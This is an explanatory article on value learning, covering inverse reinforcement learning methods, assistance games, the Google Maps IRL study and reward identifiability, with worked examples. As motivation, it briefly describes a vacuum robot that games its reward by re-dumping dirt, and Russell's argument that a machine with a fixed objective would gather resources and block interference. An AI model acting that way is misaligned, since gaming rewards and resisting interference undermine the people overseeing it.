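# Learning human preferences: inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and values that change

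## What problem is value learning meant to solve?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a machine can find out what people want, and act on it, when nobody can write the objective down correctly. Two ideas dominate the field. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's goals from their behaviour. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is.

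In most AI systems, a designer writes down a goal, or a formula that scores outcomes, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model. He points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that control theory, statistics and economics also work by fixing a quantity and then maximising or minimising it. This is fine for chess, where winning is all that matters. It causes problems when the score leaves out something that people care about, which nearly always happens outside games.

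### How a written objective goes wrong

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though nothing in the factory has malfunctioned. Wiener compared this to old stories in which magic grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

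Wiener's warning applies to machines so fast that their owners lack the information to intervene until the damage is done, a condition people tend to omit when they repeat it. A wrong purpose is survivable if somebody can step in. With such fast machines, he wrote, we had better be sure we have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He already had some evidence that machines could escape their makers' control. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the learning checkers programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them.

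*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller example from the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up some dirt. Once the floor is clean the reward stops, so the robot earns the most by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again, for ever. If the room has five patches of dirt worth one point each, cleaning each patch once earns five points, while repeatedly dumping and re-cleaning the dirt earns points without limit.

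The designer can repair this by rewarding a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning. The new reward covers the dirt but not the noise at three in the morning or the half-finished jigsaw on the carpet, and each further repair depends on somebody anticipating the gap. Better machines don't help, because a good planner will find the dumping trick that a clumsy robot might miss. Russell also argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and block attempts to interfere, because both make the objective easier to achieve.

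Russell's example from deployed technology is the software that selects content on social media. It typically maximises clicks, and he argues that it therefore learns to change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. He offers little support for this, citing a 2019 *Wired* article that he wrote with two colleagues. He claims only that the effect may be adding to polarisation.

People set each other bad targets too. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. An employer rewards one thing while hoping for another, and the employee, who has desires of his own, does what is rewarded. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think machines differ because they have no private desires. On their account, the whole problem is missing information, and if we could state the correct reward, we could program it in. Their account makes a substantial assumption about how training works, namely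 that a machine ends up pursuing the reward its designers gave it. But it explains why value learning concentrates on getting information from the person to the machine.

### The proposal

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell suggested that designers replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
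2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Behaviour" is meant broadly here. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even artifacts and social structures as evidence of what people want.

Value learning is meant to make machines help people get what they want, though it is easily misread as a plan to give machines human desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with coffee. A robot that watches people in the morning will soon infer that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They want the robot to have a fixed objective, which is to get the person what the person wants. Observation changes the robot's estimate of what that is. A robot that copied its owner's desire would want coffee for itself and would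 compete with her for the last capsule.

### The same kitchen in mathematical terms

Suppose the owner of a household robot, Nora, has a drinks machine with one button for coffee and one for tea. She clearly prefers one of the drinks. The robot can press the buttons too, but it doesn't know which drink she prefers.

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its ingredients, which in Nora's kitchen look like this:

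- **States:** the mug is empty, holds coffee or holds tea.
- **Actions:** press the coffee button or press the tea button.
- **Transition probabilities:** a button delivers its drink nine times in ten, and otherwise the machine jams and the mug stays empty.
- **Reward function:** a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, here 1 when the mug fills with Nora's favourite and 0 otherwise.
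- **Discount factor:** a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, coffee that arrives one step late counts as 0.9 instead of 1, and coffee two steps late counts as 0.81. The episode ends when the mug is filled.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. If Nora is a coffee drinker, her best policy is to press the coffee button until coffee comes. The value V of that policy is the discounted reward she can expect from it. She gets her coffee at once with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 she is back where she started, one step later:

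V = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 0.989.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. IRL instead infers Nora's reward function from her button presses. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's reason for doing this rather than just imitating her, which is that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Knowing that Nora likes coffee would still help the robot if she replaced the machine with a kettle and a cafetière, which would make "press the left button" useless.

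To infer a person's preferences from presses, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how what a person wants is linked to what the person does. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the action that best achieves what they want. Russell objects to this model with the example of a chess game. The loser made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that he preferred to lose.

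The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, under which people mostly choose well and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Write θ for the reward parameter, the unknown quantity that fixes which reward function Nora has; here θ is either "coffee" or "tea". Write Q(s, a; θ) for the discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. The probability that she takes action a is then

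P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to her. The number β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she presses buttons at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. (Conventions differ. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, divide by β where this formula multiplies, so in their version zero means a perfectly rational person.)

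For a coffee drinker, the coffee button has a Q of about 0.989 and the tea button about 0.089, a gap of 0.9. With β = 2, she is exp(1.8) ≈ 6 times as likely to press coffee as tea, so she presses coffee 86% of the time. If she instead likes tea nearly as much, with a cup worth 0.8 to her, pressing tea by mistake makes little difference to her, and she presses coffee only 59% of the time.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person chooses perfectly, but for reasons the observer cannot see. A coffee drinker who presses the tea button may have hit it by mistake, or she may want tea because she has a sore throat. Both interpretations predict the same choice frequencies, so counting button presses cannot distinguish them. The difference still matters for a helpful robot, which should correct a mistake but bring her the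 tea if she wants it.

### From evidence to action

The robot represents what it has learned as a belief, a probability distribution over θ. It updates this belief using Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each θ proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed action under that θ.

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′), summed over every candidate θ′.

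Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that Nora is a coffee drinker. On Monday she presses coffee, which is six times as likely if she is a coffee drinker, and the probability rises to 86%. She presses coffee again on Tuesday, and it rises to 97%. On Wednesday she presses tea, and it drops back to 86%.

A robot that assumes the person is perfectly rational would be certain after Monday, with only one hypothesis left. On Wednesday it would observe something that this hypothesis ruled out, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. A robot learning from real people has to allow for some error just to be able to keep updating its beliefs.

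Once the robot can act, its problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must act on a belief about it. Here, the hidden part of the state is Nora's taste. The robot can also ask Nora what she wants, which takes one step, and we assume she answers truthfully. If the robot's belief is fifty-fifty, picking a drink and sticking with it is worth half of 0.989, about 0.49. Asking and then making the right drink is worth 0.9 × 0.989, about 0.89, so the robot should ask. Guessing is better than asking only when the robot is more than 90% sure, so on this week's evidence it would ask after Monday, stop asking after Tuesday, and start again after Wednesday's tea.

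The robot asks because it is trying to maximise Nora's reward, doesn't know what that is, and can easily find out, not because anyone programmed it to be polite.

Uncertainty about the objective is useful only if the robot's behaviour can reduce it. If the robot could neither ask nor watch, it could replace the two possible reward functions with their average and treat that as a known objective, without changing its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* that agents in an MDP can always ignore uncertainty about reward in this way if they have no means of learning more. Russell makes the same observation to explain what is new in his proposal, which is a flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running.

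### Values, preferences and rewards

The field uses several terms for what it tries to learn. A reward is the number attached to one situation and action. "Value" in the technical sense, written V above, is the total discounted reward that someone can expect. A preference is a ranking of options, and Russell uses the word for a ranking of gambles between complete futures. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be treated as maximising the expected value of some numerical score.

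In everyday speech, though, values are what people consider important, and a ranking may not capture them. Nora may think that she ought to drink less coffee, or object to how the plantation treats its workers, and press the button anyway. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, warns that satisfying the preferences people reveal in their choices does not guarantee an ethical or prudent outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject equating values with preferences, partly because some values may not be comparable on a single scale.

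Much of the technical literature doesn't address this question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works on human feedback and language-model assistants, so the finding is better evidence about that line of research than about IRL. But the substitution is just as common in IRL, where "learning human values" usually means estimating a reward function.

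### Where the ideas came from

Long before AI researchers took up the problem, economists were inferring what people prefer from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Daniel McFadden turned this into a statistical method for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. Russell posed the problem for AI in 1998. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for recovering one. Economists wanted to predict the effects of new policies and AI researchers wanted to train machines from demonstrations, but they separately arrived at nearly the same mathematics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out to prove that the economists' model and the version of IRL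 built on the Boltzmann formula are equivalent. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a study that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. All this work assumes that the person behaves as if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called the assistance game, in which Nora knows that the robot is trying to learn and can choose to teach it.

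## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from behaviour?

An IRL problem is an MDP with the reward function missing. The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and has either the person's whole policy or a record of what she did. The task is to find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal.

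A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. So an IRL method needs both a way to check that a reward fits the behaviour and a rule for choosing among the many rewards that do.

### Making the observed choice the best one

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the definition of an optimal policy: in every state, the person's action must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities when the person follows her policy and Pₐ for the table when she takes action a instead. The value of her policy is V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. As Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the current state's reward is the same whatever she does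 next, so it drops out of the comparison. Her policy is therefore optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The unknown rewards enter these inequalities linearly, so standard linear programming can search through them.

Suppose Nora always presses coffee on her drinks machine. Let x be her reward when the mug fills with coffee and y her reward when it fills with tea. Both buttons jam equally often, so the inequalities reduce to x ≥ y. This rules out a preference for tea, but it allows x = 1 and y = 0, x = 1 and y = 0.99, or zero for both.

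Ng and Russell choose the reward that maximises the total margin by which the person's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty that favours simple reward functions. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, Nora's margin of 0.9 × (x − y) is widest at x = 1 and y = −1. Under this reward, she dislikes tea as much as she likes coffee, though nothing she did suggests that she dislikes tea at all. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes rules like this as secondary objectives, which researchers choose to suit the application.

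The method also assumes perfect behaviour. If Nora presses coffee on a hundred mornings and tea on one, an observer who treats every press as optimal must conclude that x equals y.

### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a more practical aim. They could both drive, but didn't believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. So they listed features a driver might care about, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. They assumed the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s), where φ(s) gives the feature values in situation s and the weights w are unknown.

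Under this assumption the only thing that matters about a policy is how much of each feature it accumulates. They define its feature expectations as

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

and the value of the policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. And if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1. The algorithm gets there as follows:

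1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

If the first policy weaves between lanes, the next weights reward staying in the middle lane. If the new policy stays there but tailgates, the next weights penalise tailgating.

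At the end, the designer can pick one policy from the collection or combine several by choosing one at random, with set probabilities, before each drive. A combination can match the expert's averages even though no single drive resembles hers. For example, if she spends 70% of her time in the middle lane, the learner might stay there for all of seven drives in ten and never enter it in the other three.

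Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible reward, their formula gives about 5,300 demonstrations for 95% confidence. That figure covers the worst case, so easier problems may need far fewer.

The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as she does. The feature list matters more. If she cares about something that isn't on it, the learner can fall short by an amount that grows with the size of the omission. Abbeel and Ng avoid the question of how to choose one reward among many, and say that their algorithm may never find the expert's true reward. That is fine for building a self-driving car, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know what the driver cares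 about.

### Giving each reward a probability

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It gives each candidate reward a probability and updates those probabilities the way the robot did in Nora's kitchen.

Suppose Nora can drive to work by route A, which is noisy and takes 10 minutes, or route B, which is quiet and takes 15. The robot considers two hypotheses: she cares only about time, or quiet is worth 8 minutes to her. It measures value in minutes and sets β, her reliability, to 0.5.

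| Hypothesis | Value of A | Value of B | Probability that she takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only time matters | −10 | −15 | 0.076 |
| 2. Quiet is worth 8 minutes | −10 | −7 | 0.818 |

The last column comes from the gap between the two values. Under hypothesis 1, B is worse by 5, so its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 5)) ≈ 0.076. With even priors, one trip by route B raises the probability of hypothesis 2 to

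0.818 / (0.818 + 0.076) ≈ 0.92.

A second trip by B raises it to about 0.99. If she takes A on the third day, it drops back to 0.96.

These numbers depend on the assumed β and on which hypotheses the robot considers. If the robot had thought Nora much less reliable, with β = 0.1, the first trip would have raised the probability of hypothesis 2 only to 0.60. Two trips by B fit the hypothesis that quiet is worth 20 minutes even better than the hypothesis that it is worth 8, but by odds of only about 1.5 to 1, so after two days the robot's estimate of how much she values quiet comes mostly from its prior.

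Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir used a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program changes the current reward slightly and works out how well the new one explains the behaviour. It always moves to the new reward if that is more probable, and sometimes does so if it is less probable. In the long run, the program spends time on each region of possible rewards in proportion to its probability. The drawback is that it must solve the MDP again for each proposed change. As Rawat and Rust explain, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to picking the single most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be zero, so the margin method also makes an assumption about people's tastes.

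In Bayesian IRL, the robot can choose the policy that does best on average over its belief about the reward, so it doesn't have to pick a single reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) contrasts this with two other approaches. Worst-case methods look for the policy that loses least under the least favourable reward that fits the behaviour. Other methods pick one reward that fits and act on it. The paper calls this choice of reward arbitrary, and it includes maximum-entropy IRL, probably the most influential IRL method, in this last group.

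### Assuming as little as possible

Matching feature counts leaves many possible explanations, because many different mixtures of paths have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. Any other mixture would favour some paths for reasons that the data don't support. In a world without chance events, the answer has a simple form. The probability of a path is

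P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ),

where f(path) is the path's feature counts, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

To find θ, the method maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed paths. The gradient of the average log-likelihood, which says which way to adjust each weight, is

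observed feature counts − feature counts expected under θ.

Say Nora takes route B on 80% of days, and fix the penalty per minute at 0.5. With a weight of zero on quiet, the model predicts B on 7.6% of days, so the gradient is 0.80 − 0.076 = 0.724 and the weight should go up. At a weight of 3.9, the model predicts 80%, the gradient is zero and the search stops. Dividing 3.9 by 0.5 gives the value of quiet as 7.8 minutes. Without a fixed penalty, a whole line of weight pairs would fit equally well, including one where the penalty is zero.

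When a task has many steps, listing every path is hopeless. The algorithm instead repeats three operations:

1. **Backward pass.** Work out the value of each state as V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value expected afterwards. The Boltzmann formula then gives the policy.
2. **Forward pass.** Follow that policy from the starting states and add up the expected feature counts.
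3. **Update.** Move the weights along the gradient.

The standard version needs a list of all the states and their transition probabilities.

Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL can predict different behaviour from the same reward. Suppose a commuter has three equally good routes to work. One begins with a left turn, while the other two share a right turn and split later. Bayesian IRL compares the best route available after each turn, so it gives the left-hand route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Rawat and Rust count this in favour of maximum entropy. Equal probabilities are less appealing if the two right-hand routes differ only in which side of a fountain they pass, because counting them separately raises the predicted probability of a right turn from one half to two thirds.

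The 2008 version also spread probability over chance outcomes. When actions can go wrong, this makes the modelled person too fond of risk, as if she could choose how chance turns out. Ziebart's group corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. The group's first large test used over 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis, and Rawat and Rust report that the model scored nearly 80% when predicting trips outside its training data.

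### The economists' version

In a 1987 paper, John Rust studied when a maintenance manager replaces the engines of his buses. The manager's decisions show how he weighs the risk that an old engine breaks down against the price of a new one. In Rust's dynamic discrete choice model, the reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for the reasons the observer cannot see. Rust assumed that the ε(a) terms are independent from one decision to the next and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. These assumptions give the Boltzmann formula, with values that satisfy the same equations as the backward pass above.

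With the 2010 correction and the same features, the economist and the AI researcher maximise the same likelihood and get the same estimates. They differ mainly in how they interpret the extra term in those values. If two drinks are each worth v, the formula gives the choice between them a value of v + log 2. In maximum-entropy IRL, the added log 2 represents a taste for randomness, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should have one. In the economic model, having both drinks available is worth more because Nora can follow her mood. That seems the better explanation for people, but it assumes that her moods are independent over time. If a cold makes her want tea all week, the formula no longer holds.

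Bayesian IRL uses a slightly different model. It applies the Boltzmann formula to the person's current choice but assumes they will make every later choice perfectly.

Rust's method solves the whole decision problem again for every set of weights it tries. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by estimating from the data how often people choose each action, then working backwards from those frequencies to the reward.

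### Doing without a model of the world

All these methods struggle when there are too many states to list or when the transition probabilities are unknown. Adversarial methods avoid these problems by training two programs against each other. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, needs only samples of behaviour. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner receives reward for behaviour that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's.

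The method imitates the expert well, but its classifier is a poor source of rewards. Once the learner copies the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 50% everywhere, which contains no information about what the expert wanted. Before that point, the classifier's scores depend on how often the expert visits each state, and therefore on how the training environment works.

Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2018 with adversarial IRL. Their classifier scores a move from state s to state s′ by

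g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is supposed to capture the reward and h how promising each state is. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained with Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, while the one using g as its reward learned to crawl. But their proof that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires a world without chance and a reward that doesn't depend on the action. Relaxing this takes extra knowledge. A 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, which Rawat and Rust describe, supplied it by assuming that giving up on a story is worth exactly zero.

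*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on the economists' shortcut and needs no specialised IRL software. It starts by using the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward, which always fits the behaviour perfectly. For Nora, that is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for route B and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for route A. This reward only restates her habits, so the researcher has to add something, such as the true reward of one reference action in each state. If route A is worth −5 (ten minutes at 0.5 a minute), then B must be worth −5 + 1.39 = −3.61, or −7.2 minutes, which again gives a value of 7.8 minutes for quiet.

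For decisions that unfold over time, the recipe is:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the person's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its predicted probabilities.
2. Subtract the known reward of the reference action, and use repeated regressions to estimate Q, the discounted total of the result if the person takes a given action now and the reference action ever after.
3. Set the reward of each action to its Q, minus the Q of the reference action, plus the reference action's known reward.

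In simulations with 200 recorded trajectories and a rarely used reference action, the method's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for an earlier method called DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.70 respectively. The reference action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they test how well the method estimates a reward, but not whether a researcher studying real people would know the reference action's reward.

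### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) ran the Google Maps study mentioned earlier and reported it in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They believe it is the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting. They modelled the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states. Fitting the 360 million parameters to the 110 million trips took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster.

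Their headline gain of 16 to 24% is a relative improvement in exact matches, which are trips where the suggested route is identical to the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 43% to 50% of trips, a gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, they rose from about 45% to 56%, a gain of 24.1%.

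The new algorithm accounts for little of this. It beat the next-best IRL method by 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Making the reward more flexible helped much more. For cars in the nine cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of trips and a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5%. Giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward raised this to 49.3%.

Some of those 360 million parameters correct errors in the map data rather than reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the error and improved the directions. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation at the time, so some of them presumably reflect the app's earlier advice as well as the travellers' preferences.

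The algorithm assumes that a driver makes Boltzmann-style choices for a fixed number of steps and then follows the single best path. Setting that number to ten gave the best routes, slightly better than those from maximum entropy over the whole trip, and also reduced training time. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing the options nearby and approximating the rest.

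### When a reward is better than a copy

An alternative to inverse reinforcement learning is imitation, which trains a program to predict what the person would do in each state and then do the same. Imitation is simpler and needs no assumption about what people are trying to achieve. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the program into a situation the person never demonstrated, where it makes larger mistakes, and the total loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

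If the world stays the same, though, a recovered reward may add nothing to a description of the agent's habits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that a reward that only restates those habits compares any two policies exactly as the recovered reward does, provided the transition probabilities and discount factor don't change.

Learning a reward becomes more useful than copying a policy when the goal changes. A copied policy for Google Maps would have to specify what to do at every location for every destination, which is 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs for 200 million states. A reward needs one number for each possible move, and an ordinary route-finding program can then plan routes from those numbers, including for trips nobody has made.

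A learned reward can also help when the world changes, but only if it has the right form. Suppose roadworks add 10 minutes to route B. A copy of Nora's policy still takes B on 80% of days, and the restated-habits reward gives the same result because it contains only her old frequencies. The reward written in terms of minutes and quiet gives B −25 + 7.8 ≈ −17 and A −10, so the preferred route switches to A. This reward transfers because Nora dislikes each minute of travel as much during the roadworks as before. The Nottingham correction would be useless on a new road, and when Barnes and colleagues tried each region's reward model in other regions, accuracy dropped.

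Economists have the best evidence that this kind of transfer works with real people. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such successes depend on assumptions that are hard to check from the original behaviour alone. More varied behaviour helps to identify the reward. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that for Boltzmann-style choosers, observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. For example, the robot would learn things from watching Nora commute during a week of roadworks that it might not learn from years of her ordinary commuting.

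## Why do many rewards fit the same behaviour?

Even with the right human model and an unlimited record of Nora's behaviour, the robot may be unable to work out her reward function, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out that function. If the data would only narrow the candidates to a group, researchers call the reward partially identifiable. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the rewards in the group differ and what the robot will use them for.

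### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Some reward functions differ only in their units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a perfect planner behaves the same way in every environment if we multiply all her rewards by a positive number or add the same constant to each of them. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore describe the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. No experiment can distinguish these two reward functions, but there is no need to, since they lead to the same behaviour.

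The proof that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best behaviour applies only to worlds that never end. A constant can change it if the person controls how long she collects it. If Nora could wait instead of pressing a button, a bonus of 1 for every step until the mug is full would give her a reason never to fill it.

Other ambiguities come from the environment, and changing it can remove them. Amin and Singh give the example of someone in a maze who always takes the shortest path to square x. She may like only x, or she may also like square y, but less, and pass through it when it is on a shortest path to x. Suppose we move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4. If she now goes to y, we learn that she likes y and roughly how much. With a discount factor of 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% as much to her as x.

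### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious ambiguity in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. It can change every individual reward a great deal, but it never changes which behaviour is best.

To see why, add up the extra terms along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step counts for γ times as much, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state. Over the whole path, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, and

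Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The gaps in value between actions stay the same, so the best action does too. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on those gaps, so Nora's mistakes don't help the robot tell R from R′ either.

Suppose Nora walks home from the station. The left path, which follows a river, is worth 1 to her and comes out on street A. The right path is worth 0 and comes out on street B. Walking home from either street is worth 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Let Φ be −3 on street A and 0 everywhere else.

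| | True reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking Left | 1 | −2 |
| Taking Right | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving A | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole walk by Left** | **1** | **1** |
| **Whole walk by Right** | **0** | **0** |

The reshaped reward works like a deposit. Nora pays 3 to enter street A and gets it back when she leaves.

### When the world changes

Now the council reroutes the paths so that Left comes out on street B and Right comes out on street A. The river is still on the left, so Left is still better for Nora, by 1 to 0. But a robot using the reshaped reward calculates a total of −2 + 0 = −2 for Left and 0 + 3 = 3 for Right, so it sends her right. The reshaped reward still subtracts 3 on the left path, but it adds 3 on street A, where the right path now leads.

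If the robot knew which part of the −2 was a deposit, it could move the charge to the right path. But it has learned only one number for each action in each state, and Nora's old walks contain no information about how to split it.

The ambiguity gets worse if the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose Nora presses the coffee button on a drinks machine that delivers coffee nine times in ten and otherwise jams. If coffee is worth 1 to her and a jam 0, pressing the button gives her an average reward of 0.9. The average would also be 0.9 if coffee were worth 0 and a jam after pressing that button were worth 9. Both rewards predict the same behaviour with this machine, but Nora would prefer a machine that never jams only under the first.

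Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an action's transition probabilities have changed since the robot learned the reward, then for any value you pick, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that expected reward. So without further assumptions, a robot that learned from Nora's choices in the old environment has no guarantee about such actions in the new one. The designer can rule out the jam problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action, provided that's true. But as the walk home shows, this assumption doesn't rule out potential shaping.

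### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the robot has unlimited data of various kinds. The table leaves out steps that can never happen, since no data can show their reward.

| What the robot observes | Which rewards it can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | All those that make the same actions optimal |
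| Boltzmann choices of actions | Those that differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete paths | Those that differ by potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Boltzmann comparisons of path fragments of any length | None |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | At least those that differ in scale, and in some environments all those that rank single steps the same way and agree on which are worth zero |

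Nora's mistakes help the robot work out how much more she values coffee than tea. If she always pressed coffee, the robot would learn only that coffee is worth at least as much to her as tea. If she presses it 86% of the time and the robot knows that β is 2, it can calculate that pressing coffee is worth about 0.9 more to her than pressing tea. Each button works nine times in ten, so coffee is worth about 1 more than tea. The robot still can't tell whether coffee and tea are worth 1 and 0 or 0 and −1, because it has never seen her choose between a drink and no drink.

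Errors in comparisons can also show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who picks the better of two options 99% of the time probably cares more about the difference than someone who picks it 60% of the time, whereas error-free answers reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly.

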